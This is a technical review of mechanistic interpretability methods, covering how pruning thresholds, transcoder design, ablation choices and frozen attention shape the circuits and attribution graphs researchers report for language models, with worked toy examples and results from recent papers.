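The bottleneck of a flow network can move when a researcher changes the capacity rule, and sceptics object that every kind of graph depends on similar choices. A readable graph leaves out most of the network. Researchers usually want it to reproduce the behaviour being studied, contain few parts and make sense to a person. Many different graphs can meet these conditions, so no single graph is the right one, and the published graph depends on the researcher's settings as well as on the network.

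### Several explanations of one small network

This argument is easiest to test on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied a tiny MLP that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses and which neurons implement them. They enumerated the circuits inside the network and the ways of reading each neuron as a gate. They also listed formulas made of AND, OR and NOT and searched the network for places that match them. They found several valid explanations and no clear, agreed criterion for choosing one.

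A made-up network with four hidden neurons shows how this can happen:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)
h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)
h₃ = ReLU(x − y)
h₄ = ReLU(y − x)
output = ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we count any output above 0.25 as a yes. If we delete h₃ and h₄, the output for a yes falls to 0.5, but every answer is still right. The remaining circuit computes "at least one input, but not both". If we delete h₁ and h₂ instead, every answer is again right, but the circuit computes "x without y, or y without x". Two researchers could therefore publish circuits that both give the right answer for every input but share no hidden neurons.

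With only four neurons, one can reasonably reply that both circuits are incomplete and that the graph of all four is correct. But nobody can read the complete graph of a language model, so researchers have to choose what to leave out. Their graphs will differ, but the differences matter only if they lead to conflicting conclusions about the network.

### Pruning thresholds

The most visible choice in an attribution graph is how much to prune. Ameisen and colleagues, who call their default thresholds arbitrary, pruned the graph for a second acronym prompt at four levels:

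| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. The smaller gain is a reason to choose an intermediate number of nodes, but these figures don't determine the exact number.

These four graphs are consistent about which nodes matter. The algorithm ranks the nodes once and cuts the list at different points, so each larger graph includes every node in the smaller ones. Claims about what is missing from a graph are less secure. These include the claim that a node is a bottleneck, which means that no path avoids it.

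These are the example graph's edges in order of their pruning scores:

| Edge | Score | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| c→t | 0.80 | 29% |
| s→a | 0.52 | 47% |
| s→b | 0.48 | 64% |
| b→c | 0.48 | 81% |
| a→c | 0.32 | 93% |
| a→t | 0.20 | 100% |

With an edge threshold of 0.98, the algorithm keeps all six edges and the graph has no bottleneck node. With a threshold of 0.90, it stops at a→c and drops a→t. Both remaining paths then cross c, which becomes a bottleneck node. Other settings give other bottlenecks:

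| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Remaining paths | Bottleneck nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (keep all) | 0.98 | s→a→t, s→a→c→t, s→b→c→t | none |
| 1 | 0.90 | s→a→c→t, s→b→c→t | c |
| 1 | 0.80 | s→b→c→t | b and c |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | s→a→t, s→a→c→t | a |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | s→a→c→t | a and c |

Pruning tends to create bottlenecks because it removes weak edges first, and a weak edge may be the only way around a node. Influence in the unpruned graph is a safer guide because it doesn't depend on the pruning threshold. With one output, a bottleneck node has an influence of exactly 1, since every path crosses it. In the example, c has an influence of 0.80, so four fifths of the influence on t passes through c, and c becomes a bottleneck only after pruning.

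### The cut-off that selects the features

Even an unpruned attribution graph depends on a cut-off, because its nodes are the active features and a rule in the sparse network determines which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines this rule in small, open Pythia language models. The sparse autoencoders score every feature, keep the k highest positive scores and set the rest to zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, they keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position.

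Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 4 and 3.9, so the first two are active and the third is zero. A researcher then switches off an earlier feature, which raises the third score by 0.2. The third feature jumps from 0 to 4.1 and the second drops from 4 to 0. The usual graph predicts no change, because it contains only the two features that were active originally, and their scores stayed the same.

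Such jumps are common. In five pairs of publicly available autoencoders, switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that started or stopped being active accounted for most of the measured change. With autoencoders that keep every positive score, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change, because their values rise gradually from zero. The transcoders for Claude may have a similar problem, because their JumpReLU activations also jump.

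Li proposes adding the predicted changes to all the scores, including those of inactive features, and then selecting the top k again. For one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median error in predicting the next layer's features from 0.74 to 0.12, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But these better predictions gave worse estimates of the model's output on subject–verb agreement than the usual graph did, because the features entering and leaving the list implied a larger change than the model actually underwent. A graph can describe the autoencoder's behaviour more accurately while becoming less accurate about the model, which supports the sceptic's view that the list of nodes partly reflects the tool.

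The same cut-off also makes graphs look more different than they are. Li compared autoencoders trained from different random starting points. When each autoencoder kept only its own active features, much of a graph failed to carry over from one autoencoder to another, but the missing part lay on features just below the cut-off.

### Thousands of settings for one circuit

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks involve more choices, including the replacement values, how to score edges and how to measure success. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested the combined effect of these choices. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would document a system the same way.

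Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven things: the scoring objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One scoring objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In about half of them, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

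The two most common claims conflict. The first, that the behaviour is distributed and located in early layers, is based on 41% of the circuits, and the second, that it is sparse and located in late layers, is based on 28%. Of all pairs of settings, 73.2% gave different claims. The table shows how this rate changes when some of the differences between settings are held constant.

| What the comparison covers | Pairs with different claims |
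|---|---|
| Full claim, all settings | 73.2% |
| Full claim, same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only, circuits of any size | 57.3% |
| Layers only, circuits of the same size | 27.1% |
| Layers only, random circuits of the same size | 38.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of whether analysts would agree on where in the model a behaviour is located. Pairs of discovered circuits match more often than pairs of random ones, so discovered circuits contain real information about the model. But more than a quarter of pairs differ even on a question as coarse as which third of the model matters most.

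Mahale also measured overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 4%, but this understates how well the circuits agree, because they ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1% with it, and about 18% of pairs combined these two sizes. Overlap at the median size was about 45 times what would be expected by chance.

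Many of the circuits also performed the task poorly. The smallest ones picked the right name about half the time, no better than guessing, and a third of the circuits had only 10 edges. Disagreement between circuits that don't perform the task is weak evidence that working circuits disagree. But published methods produced these circuits, and each circuit had passed the threshold set for its metric.

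Circuits with different edges might still be interchangeable (discussed two sections below). Mahale tested this by checking whether circuits succeed on the same prompts. They agreed barely more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa was also close to zero among the largest circuits, but these were right about 95% of the time, so the low value means only that their few mistakes fell on different prompts.

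The study covers one model and one task, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. It also leaves out some reasonable options, such as Li and Janson's optimal constants, because the software library does not include them. Standardising any single choice solves only part of the problem. Keeping the evaluation metric the same helped most. Keeping the ablation method the same lowered the rate of differing claims only to 70%, although the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts explained most of the variation in circuit size.

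### Different samples of prompts

In Mahale's study, the random seed determined which prompts the analyst used, and fixing it made almost no difference because the other settings alone caused so much disagreement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) isolated the effect of the prompts in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result, and ask how much it would change with another sample.

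They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts, without gradient approximation. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean effect. An edge's effect therefore varies between prompts even when the task and the type of replacement stay the same. With edge attribution patching, which approximates the effect using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added considerable noise.

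They then used the bootstrap, drawing 100 new sets of prompts from the original set. Each new set was the same size as the original, with repeats allowed, and was used to search for a circuit. Across three language models and three tasks, the average overlap between two of these circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated sets of prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. The repeats leave a bootstrap sample with fewer distinct prompts, which may explain the lower overlap. Circuits were more consistent in GPT-2 small than in Llama 3.2 1B, so the inconsistency may be worse in larger models.

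Changing the method had a larger effect. These are four of the circuits from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B for completing a span of years with a later year. An error is a prompt on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Scoring method | Averaging | Replacement | Edges | Errors | Overlap with reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, inputs | sum | mean | 28 | 19% | 1 (reference) |
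| Integrated gradients, inputs | sum | corrupted | 16 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | sum | corrupted | 17 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | median | corrupted | 10 | 20% | 0.09 |

The third circuit shares only four edges with the reference circuit, yet the two match the model about equally often. This is stronger evidence for the sceptic than low overlap alone, because accuracy gives no reason to prefer either circuit. The other two tasks are less informative. The circuits for indirect objects had between 3 and 12 edges and failed to match the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them was a good explanation.

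Unstable circuits do not prove that several explanations are equally valid. Méloux and colleagues note that some of the variation may come from small samples or poor approximations, which better methods could reduce. The XOR networks show a different problem, which more data could not have fixed because the researchers already knew the output for every possible input.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) suggests that sample size explains part of the variation. It repeated the search for circuits that recognise particular classes of image in two vision transformers. The circuits varied between runs, but some edges appeared in every run, and agreement increased steadily with the number of images.

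### Comparing the sizes of circuits

Researchers sometimes use circuit size to measure how simple a network's computation is. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows that comparisons of circuit size between networks depend on how accurate the circuits have to be. Elimadi fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 small on ordinary text and others on the same text with adversarial training. This training slightly changes the token embeddings in whatever way most increases the model's loss, with the aim of making the model robust to such changes. All the models could still identify indirect objects almost perfectly.

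Elimadi ranked the edges with integrated gradients and counted how many were necessary to recover a given share of the behaviour:

| Circuit faithfulness required | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the ordinary model has the smaller circuit. At 85%, the two circuits are the same size, and at 95%, the ordinary model's circuit has eight times as many edges as the other, about half of the edges in its graph. An analyst who used a single cut-off could report any of these three results, depending on the cut-off chosen.

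The results at different cut-offs are not equally reliable, however. When Elimadi repeated the experiment with a different training text, the robust model had the smaller circuit at 70% as well. Its advantage at 90% and 95% appeared with both texts and in every robust model. An analyst can therefore use a curve of this kind to distinguish a stable finding from one that depends on the cut-off. Summarising the curve in one number makes the result depend on the analyst's choice again. The area under the curve favours the ordinary model, 0.87 to 0.60, because that model's small partial circuits recover more of the behaviour.

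Even the same cut-off can shrink some graphs more than others. FLUX.1, the image model in *DifFRACT*, processes image patches and text tokens in separate streams. The method prunes each stream separately, keeping the features that together account for 80% of that stream's influence, because a joint ranking could remove one stream entirely from some layers. Pruning reduced the median size of graphs explaining image features from 900 nodes to 310, and of those explaining text features from 1,010 to 493.

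The paper attributes this to how the influence is distributed. If five nodes have 60%, 25%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the influence, the first two are enough to reach 80%, but if each has 20%, four are needed. The smaller image graphs were also less complete. On average, features accounted for 46% of what the image graphs had to explain and error nodes for another 30%, compared with 84% and 3.5% for the text graphs. The node counts therefore don't show that the model computes image features in a simpler way.

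### Graphs that have to withstand an adversary

The size of a graph also depends on what researchers do to the parts they leave out. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use pieces of the model's weights as nodes. They split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the model's activity and writes another. Training looks for a split in which few subcomponents are necessary on any given input. The weight of an edge is

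attribution = gradient × activation of the source × importance of the source

where the gradient excludes effects that pass through other subcomponents, and the importance ranges from 0 (removable on this input) to 1. Unlike a transcoder, the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They looked for the subcomponents responsible in two ways. One search required the prediction to hold when everything outside the graph was removed completely. It found 6 subcomponents. The other also required the prediction to withstand partial removals, including the combination that an optimiser found most damaging. It found 150. The table gives the probability of "her" in each case:

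| Treatment of everything outside the graph | Graph of 6 | Graph of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed in random proportions | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed in the most damaging proportions found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

If a subcomponent plays no part in the prediction, removing all or half of it should do no harm. The graph of 6 subcomponents fails this test, so the ones it omits do matter. It still identifies a route that is enough to produce the word, since its subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest ones in the two main pathways of the larger graph. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb. The small graph lacks the subcomponents that suppress competing predictions. On a second task, closing an angle bracket, the two searches found 14 and 158 subcomponents.

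Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same weakness, because it never tested circuits against the worst combination of removals. But their comparison exaggerates the difference in size. For the princess prompt, the search that found 6 subcomponents also penalized graph size about 11 times as heavily as the one that found 150. The adversarial test shows that 6 subcomponents are too few, but it doesn't establish that 150 is the right number.

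An adversary can also be too strong. Every large network has slight interference between parts that are otherwise unused, and an optimiser with enough freedom can combine these effects until they change the output. Requiring complete robustness could then force a graph to include parts that most researchers would call irrelevant. In tests of the decomposition as a whole, outputs changed moderately after 20 steps of adversarial search and drastically after 320, so the number of steps is another threshold to choose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing it on the ablations and edits researchers expect to make, which is sensible but makes the graph depend on its intended use.

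### Edges that survive every setting

Defenders of these methods can report results for many settings and draw conclusions only from what the results have in common, without showing that one setting is correct. Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing every circuit with its average overlap under the bootstrap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if that average is at least 0.8 over at least 100 samples, well above their own average of 0.56.

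*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies a similar idea to attribution graphs. It prunes one graph several times, each with a different combination of node and edge thresholds, and keeps only the edges that survive every time. One combination must pair a strict node threshold with a lenient edge threshold, and another must do the reverse. If both thresholds tightened together, the shared edges would just be those of the strictest graph.

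With nine combinations, two pruned graphs of the same prompt overlapped by only 0.33 on average in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B. The shared core was about 40 times smaller than all the pruned graphs combined, but in Gemma it still contained about 81% of the full graph's total edge weight. Parekh copied the activations of the core's nodes from one prompt into another and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the combined pruned graphs.

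These results show that graphs with little overlap can still share their most important part. This is partly expected, because every combination ranks edges by the same influence scores, and edges with high scores survive almost any threshold. In a separate test with 25 combinations, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one. The nodes in the shared core produced only 57% of the shift that all the nodes did. The experiments used short factual prompts, so the results may differ for longer reasoning.

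A shared core is also a poor guide to bottlenecks. In the example graph, one setting keeps every edge except a→t, and another removes b. The edges common to both form the single path s→a→c→t, so a and c are bottleneck nodes in the core, although the full graph has none. An alternative path disappears from the core if any setting removes one of its edges. Researchers can therefore trust the core as a list of strong edges, but not as evidence that the network has no other routes.

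A simpler defence, from Ameisen and colleagues, is that an attribution graph is only a source of hypotheses to test in the original model. Suppressing a feature in that model has the same effect whether the idea for the experiment came from a graph with 27 nodes or 236.

This defence works for the connections that researchers test, and it can also expose a false bottleneck. If pruning removes b from the example graph, every remaining path crosses a, so suppressing a should reduce t to 0. In the full graph, t falls only to 2.4. An experimenter would learn that a is not a bottleneck, but would need a less heavily pruned graph to find b.

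## Whether the graph's paths are the model's own

Pruning can remove paths that a model uses. An attribution graph can also contain paths that the model does not use, because researchers calculate it from a replacement model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms put a list in the same order, so a sorted list does not show which algorithm produced it.

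Researchers who use transcoders can reasonably reply that they train the transcoder to match the output of every MLP block, so the replacement model has to agree with the original after each layer as well as at the end. Olah points out that a sorting program that had to match another's memory after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. Critics answer that the agreement is imperfect, and that cross-layer transcoders weaken the constraint. A feature that reads the residual stream at layer 1 can supply the output of layer 5, so matching layer 5's output does not guarantee that the replacement model went through layers 2 to 4.

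### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues published three measurements for their 18-layer research model, using transcoders of up to 10 million features:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model picks the same next token as the original, with no errors corrected | 50% of prompts |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the effect of switching it off | 0.72 |
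| Cosine similarity between the two models' responses, one layer after a disturbance | about 0.8 |

Next-token agreement between a replacement model and the original model provides little evidence about whether they use the same paths. The replacement model could reach the same token by other paths, or follow the original's paths and still choose a different token because of small errors. Agreement is still a demanding test, because one mistake anywhere in the network can change the answer.

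The correlation of 0.72 comes from 20 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in each graph and measured the relative change in later features in the original model. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or a small influence but a large effect. The comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether a feature promotes or suppresses another.

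As in the acronym experiment, part of this agreement is nearly automatic, because direct edges come from the same fixed weights that carry the change. If we set b to 0 in the example graph, the input to c falls from 5 to 2 by arithmetic alone. The next prediction, that t falls by 2.4, could fail because the original model has to pass the change on through its own MLP blocks. The figure of 0.72 includes pairs joined by a direct edge, so the correlation for indirect effects alone is probably lower.

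The third measurement compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers disturbed both models at one token position, for example by changing an early feature, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 would give an error of 0.36 even if the predicted change had the best possible size, so most of the error comes from the predicted change's direction.

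Further on, the errors compound, and the response becomes much less accurate in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but their responses to disturbances were slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in size. The researchers froze attention in both models, so the test also leaves out any disagreement that attention would cause.

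These results are good evidence for the graphs' short-range links, where one feature affects another a layer or two later, but any claim about a long chain needs its own experiment.

### Shorter paths than the model's

Cross-layer transcoders make paths shorter, which might seem to avoid compounding errors. The average path length weights each path by its strength. In the example graph, the two-step path has strength 0.20 and the three-step paths have strengths 0.32 and 0.48, so the average is 2.8. This measure fell from 3.7 to 2.3 on the Copenhagen prompt.

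Some of the steps that disappear only repeat earlier ones. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so old information fades relative to new information unless later layers amplify it. Merging these steps also helps because a single missing feature can break the chain in a per-layer graph.

But the per-layer graph for this prompt contained more than repetition. A group of Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

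### A Boolean circuit with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit of a language model, so *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small network with weights set by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false), and has to decide whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

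e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c equals d, g and h are 0 and i is 0. The network therefore works in two steps, and it cannot give the answer without the second-layer neuron.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's activity perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned second-layer features that read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder activated no second-layer features at all. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with four features each responding to one of the four inputs that make the answer true. One such feature could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 for the input described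 above and 0 for the other 15. It writes the answer directly to the second layer's output.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it increases only slightly when an active feature writes to another layer. For example, if a feature has an activation of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1, and both constants in the penalty are 1, its penalty is tanh(1), or 0.76. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the concatenated vector has length √2 and the penalty rises by 0.13 to 0.89. A separate feature in the second layer would have added 0.76, about six times as much. The researchers suggest penalising the decoder vectors for each layer separately, or letting a feature write only to the next few layers, but they had not tested either remedy systematically.

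Lookup tables become impractical for larger problems. If the network had to check ten pairs of inputs instead of two, 21 neurons could do it in two steps, but a table would need 1,024 features for the true cases alone. Shortcuts that replace the whole computation may therefore be rare in language models, although a transcoder could still skip some steps.

There are signs that this happens. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. When graphs of Gemma 2 2B were built with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the direct contribution to the output came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, it came about equally from all layers.

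The two tools also produced different graphs of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation. The per-layer graph also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which had no counterpart in the cross-layer graph. These features responded to 11 of 20 newly written lists and none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. This is good evidence that the model represents something the cross-layer graph misses, but it does not prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, since nobody knows the true circuit.

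### What shortcuts do to bottleneck counts

In the Boolean network, the second-layer neuron is a bottleneck node because every path from the inputs to the answer goes through it. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this neuron with several parallel features, so the transcoder's full wiring has no bottleneck node. But on a single input that makes the answer true, only one of those features is active. An attribution graph for that input would again have a bottleneck node, but in the wrong layer and with the wrong function.

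Merging repeated features also changes the number of bottleneck nodes. If seven Copenhagen features form a chain that no path avoids, the graph has seven bottleneck nodes before merging and one after. A researcher who compares bottleneck counts between graphs should therefore use the same kind of transcoder for both.

A shortcut can be hard to detect, as the example graph shows. If the replacement model leaves out c and gives a and b direct edges of 2.6 and 2.4 to t, the output is still 5, and a and b still have influences of 0.52 and 0.48. The only difference is that c is missing, although 80% of the influence on t passed through it. Switching off a or b also has the same effect in both graphs, as long as c responds in proportion to its input.

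A threshold at c would reveal the difference. If c outputs 0 whenever its input is 4 or less, switching off a lowers c's input to 3 and t falls to 0, but the shortened graph predicts 2.4. To find a skipped step, researchers have to disturb the original model strongly enough to cross such thresholds, or change the intermediate step itself.

### Transcoders that memorise

Per-layer transcoders can also learn features that don't match how the original layer works. Olah studied a layer that computes the absolute value of each input, using one neuron for positive numbers and another for negative ones. The transcoder normally learned the same solution. Olah then repeated one data point, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the original layer treats it like any other. The sparsity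 penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three, so the transcoder can lower its training loss by memorising a frequent input.

The two mechanisms give the same output on the repeated point but respond differently nearby. Suppose the memorising feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to the first three outputs. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 should change only the first output, but this feature raises all three to 1.1.

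The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The memorising feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents these results as preliminary and expects a perfect match to be undesirable in real models, because superposition blurs the Jacobian.

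Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a model's own weights into parts, think the more general cause is that transcoders compute with functions of a different form from the network's.

### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph can have the right edges and still leave out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method freezes the attention patterns.

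The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model chooses option B, 1945, and the graph traces this choice to the letter B in the question, but it does not show how the model identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is the product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If we write the stream at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

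score = Σ f(i) · f(j) · w(i, j)

Here i indexes the features at the attending position, and j indexes those at the position it might attend to. The activations are f(i) and f(j), and w(i, j) is a fixed number that depends on the head's query and key matrices. A pair with activations 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 3 to the score. The full sum also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions query-key attributions, and they also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

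For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to the option marked by "correct answer" features, and moving these features to other options supported this explanation.

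The original graphs could miss much of how a model reaches its answer. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong input from broadly similar features on the word "banana". But different heads carried these edges, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it did not. Changing one "red" and one "yellow" feature in the input to these heads turned "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the right colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does.

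The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. Each edge now spans one layer, but edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The attributions are incomplete because they explain the score of one position at a time. Positions compete for attention, so a full explanation must also cover why the head did not attend elsewhere, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand.

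Retraining a model can make its attention simpler to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that in a version of GPT-2 retrained to have sparse attention, 90% of the attribution came from, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. However, the resulting graph explains the retrained model, and ordinary GPT-2 may compute the same answer differently.

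### Where error nodes end the trail

Query-key attributions did not fully explain how the model answers multiple-choice questions. When Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how the "correct answer" features arise, error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

In the worst cases, error nodes hide almost everything. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters and irregular capitals, for malware that searches for passwords. Haiku refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request. The transcoder had presumably seen little such text in training. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because unusual inputs are often the ones that most need explaining.

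Error nodes can also create false bottlenecks. If node b in the example graph becomes an error node, every remaining path from s to t passes through node a. The model still has its route through b, but node a looks indispensable in the graph.

The errors also make predictions worse. The local replacement model adds them back as constants, so they stay the same when something earlier changes. If we switch off s, the original model's output falls from 5 to 0. With b held at 3 as an error, the replacement model predicts that t falls only to 2.4.

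### The greater-than task

In GPT-2 small, researchers can compare a transcoder with a mechanism that was already known, which is rarely possible. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the results of applying a cross-layer transcoder to the same model.

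The transcoder had 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 were active on each token. The replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers drew the graph for the 1711 prompt, chose its most influential features, and measured how each one affected every possible end year for about 100 starting years.

Many of the features were relevant. In ordinary text, several responded just before the larger number in a sequence, such as dates, prices or percentages. But the features only partly matched the known neurons. The strongest feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in year 90. Another affected the output only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for year 11. Goodfire also found features that promoted even numbers or multiples of five, and these features have no clear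 counterpart among the neurons.

The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, as one would expect if sparsity encourages shortcuts. Two less worrying explanations are that the researchers chose all the features from one prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many, and that they measured each feature's direct effect on the output but not its interactions with other features. The replication shows that a transcoder can find the right subject matter without much manual work, but it is weaker evidence that the transcoder's features divide up the computation as the model does.

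### Neurons as nodes

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids the transcoder. The usual objection is that neurons are polysemantic and that a behaviour involves too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because many used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a method that freezes the nonlinear steps and needs only one backward pass.

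They tested circuits in the original Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all the behaviour, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

They also looked for the Dallas–Texas–Austin path in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's first answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. These results agree with the findings from transcoders in Claude and Gemma,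 and agreement across methods and models is better evidence for the intermediate step than any one graph.

A neuron graph has no error nodes, but it is complex. Preserving just over 80% of the behaviour on subject–verb agreement took about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues consider even the number of neurons too large for a person to interpret easily, so they later automated grouping and labelling in *ADAG*. The edges also come from a linear approximation with frozen attention, so a neuron graph explains the "Aunt Sally" prompt no better than a transcoder graph does.

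Neurons and transcoder features overlap, which makes the choice between them less stark. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In late layers, these "neuron features" often account for about half or more of all feature activity. They also make up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes in the last third of layers for all but one of the transcoders.

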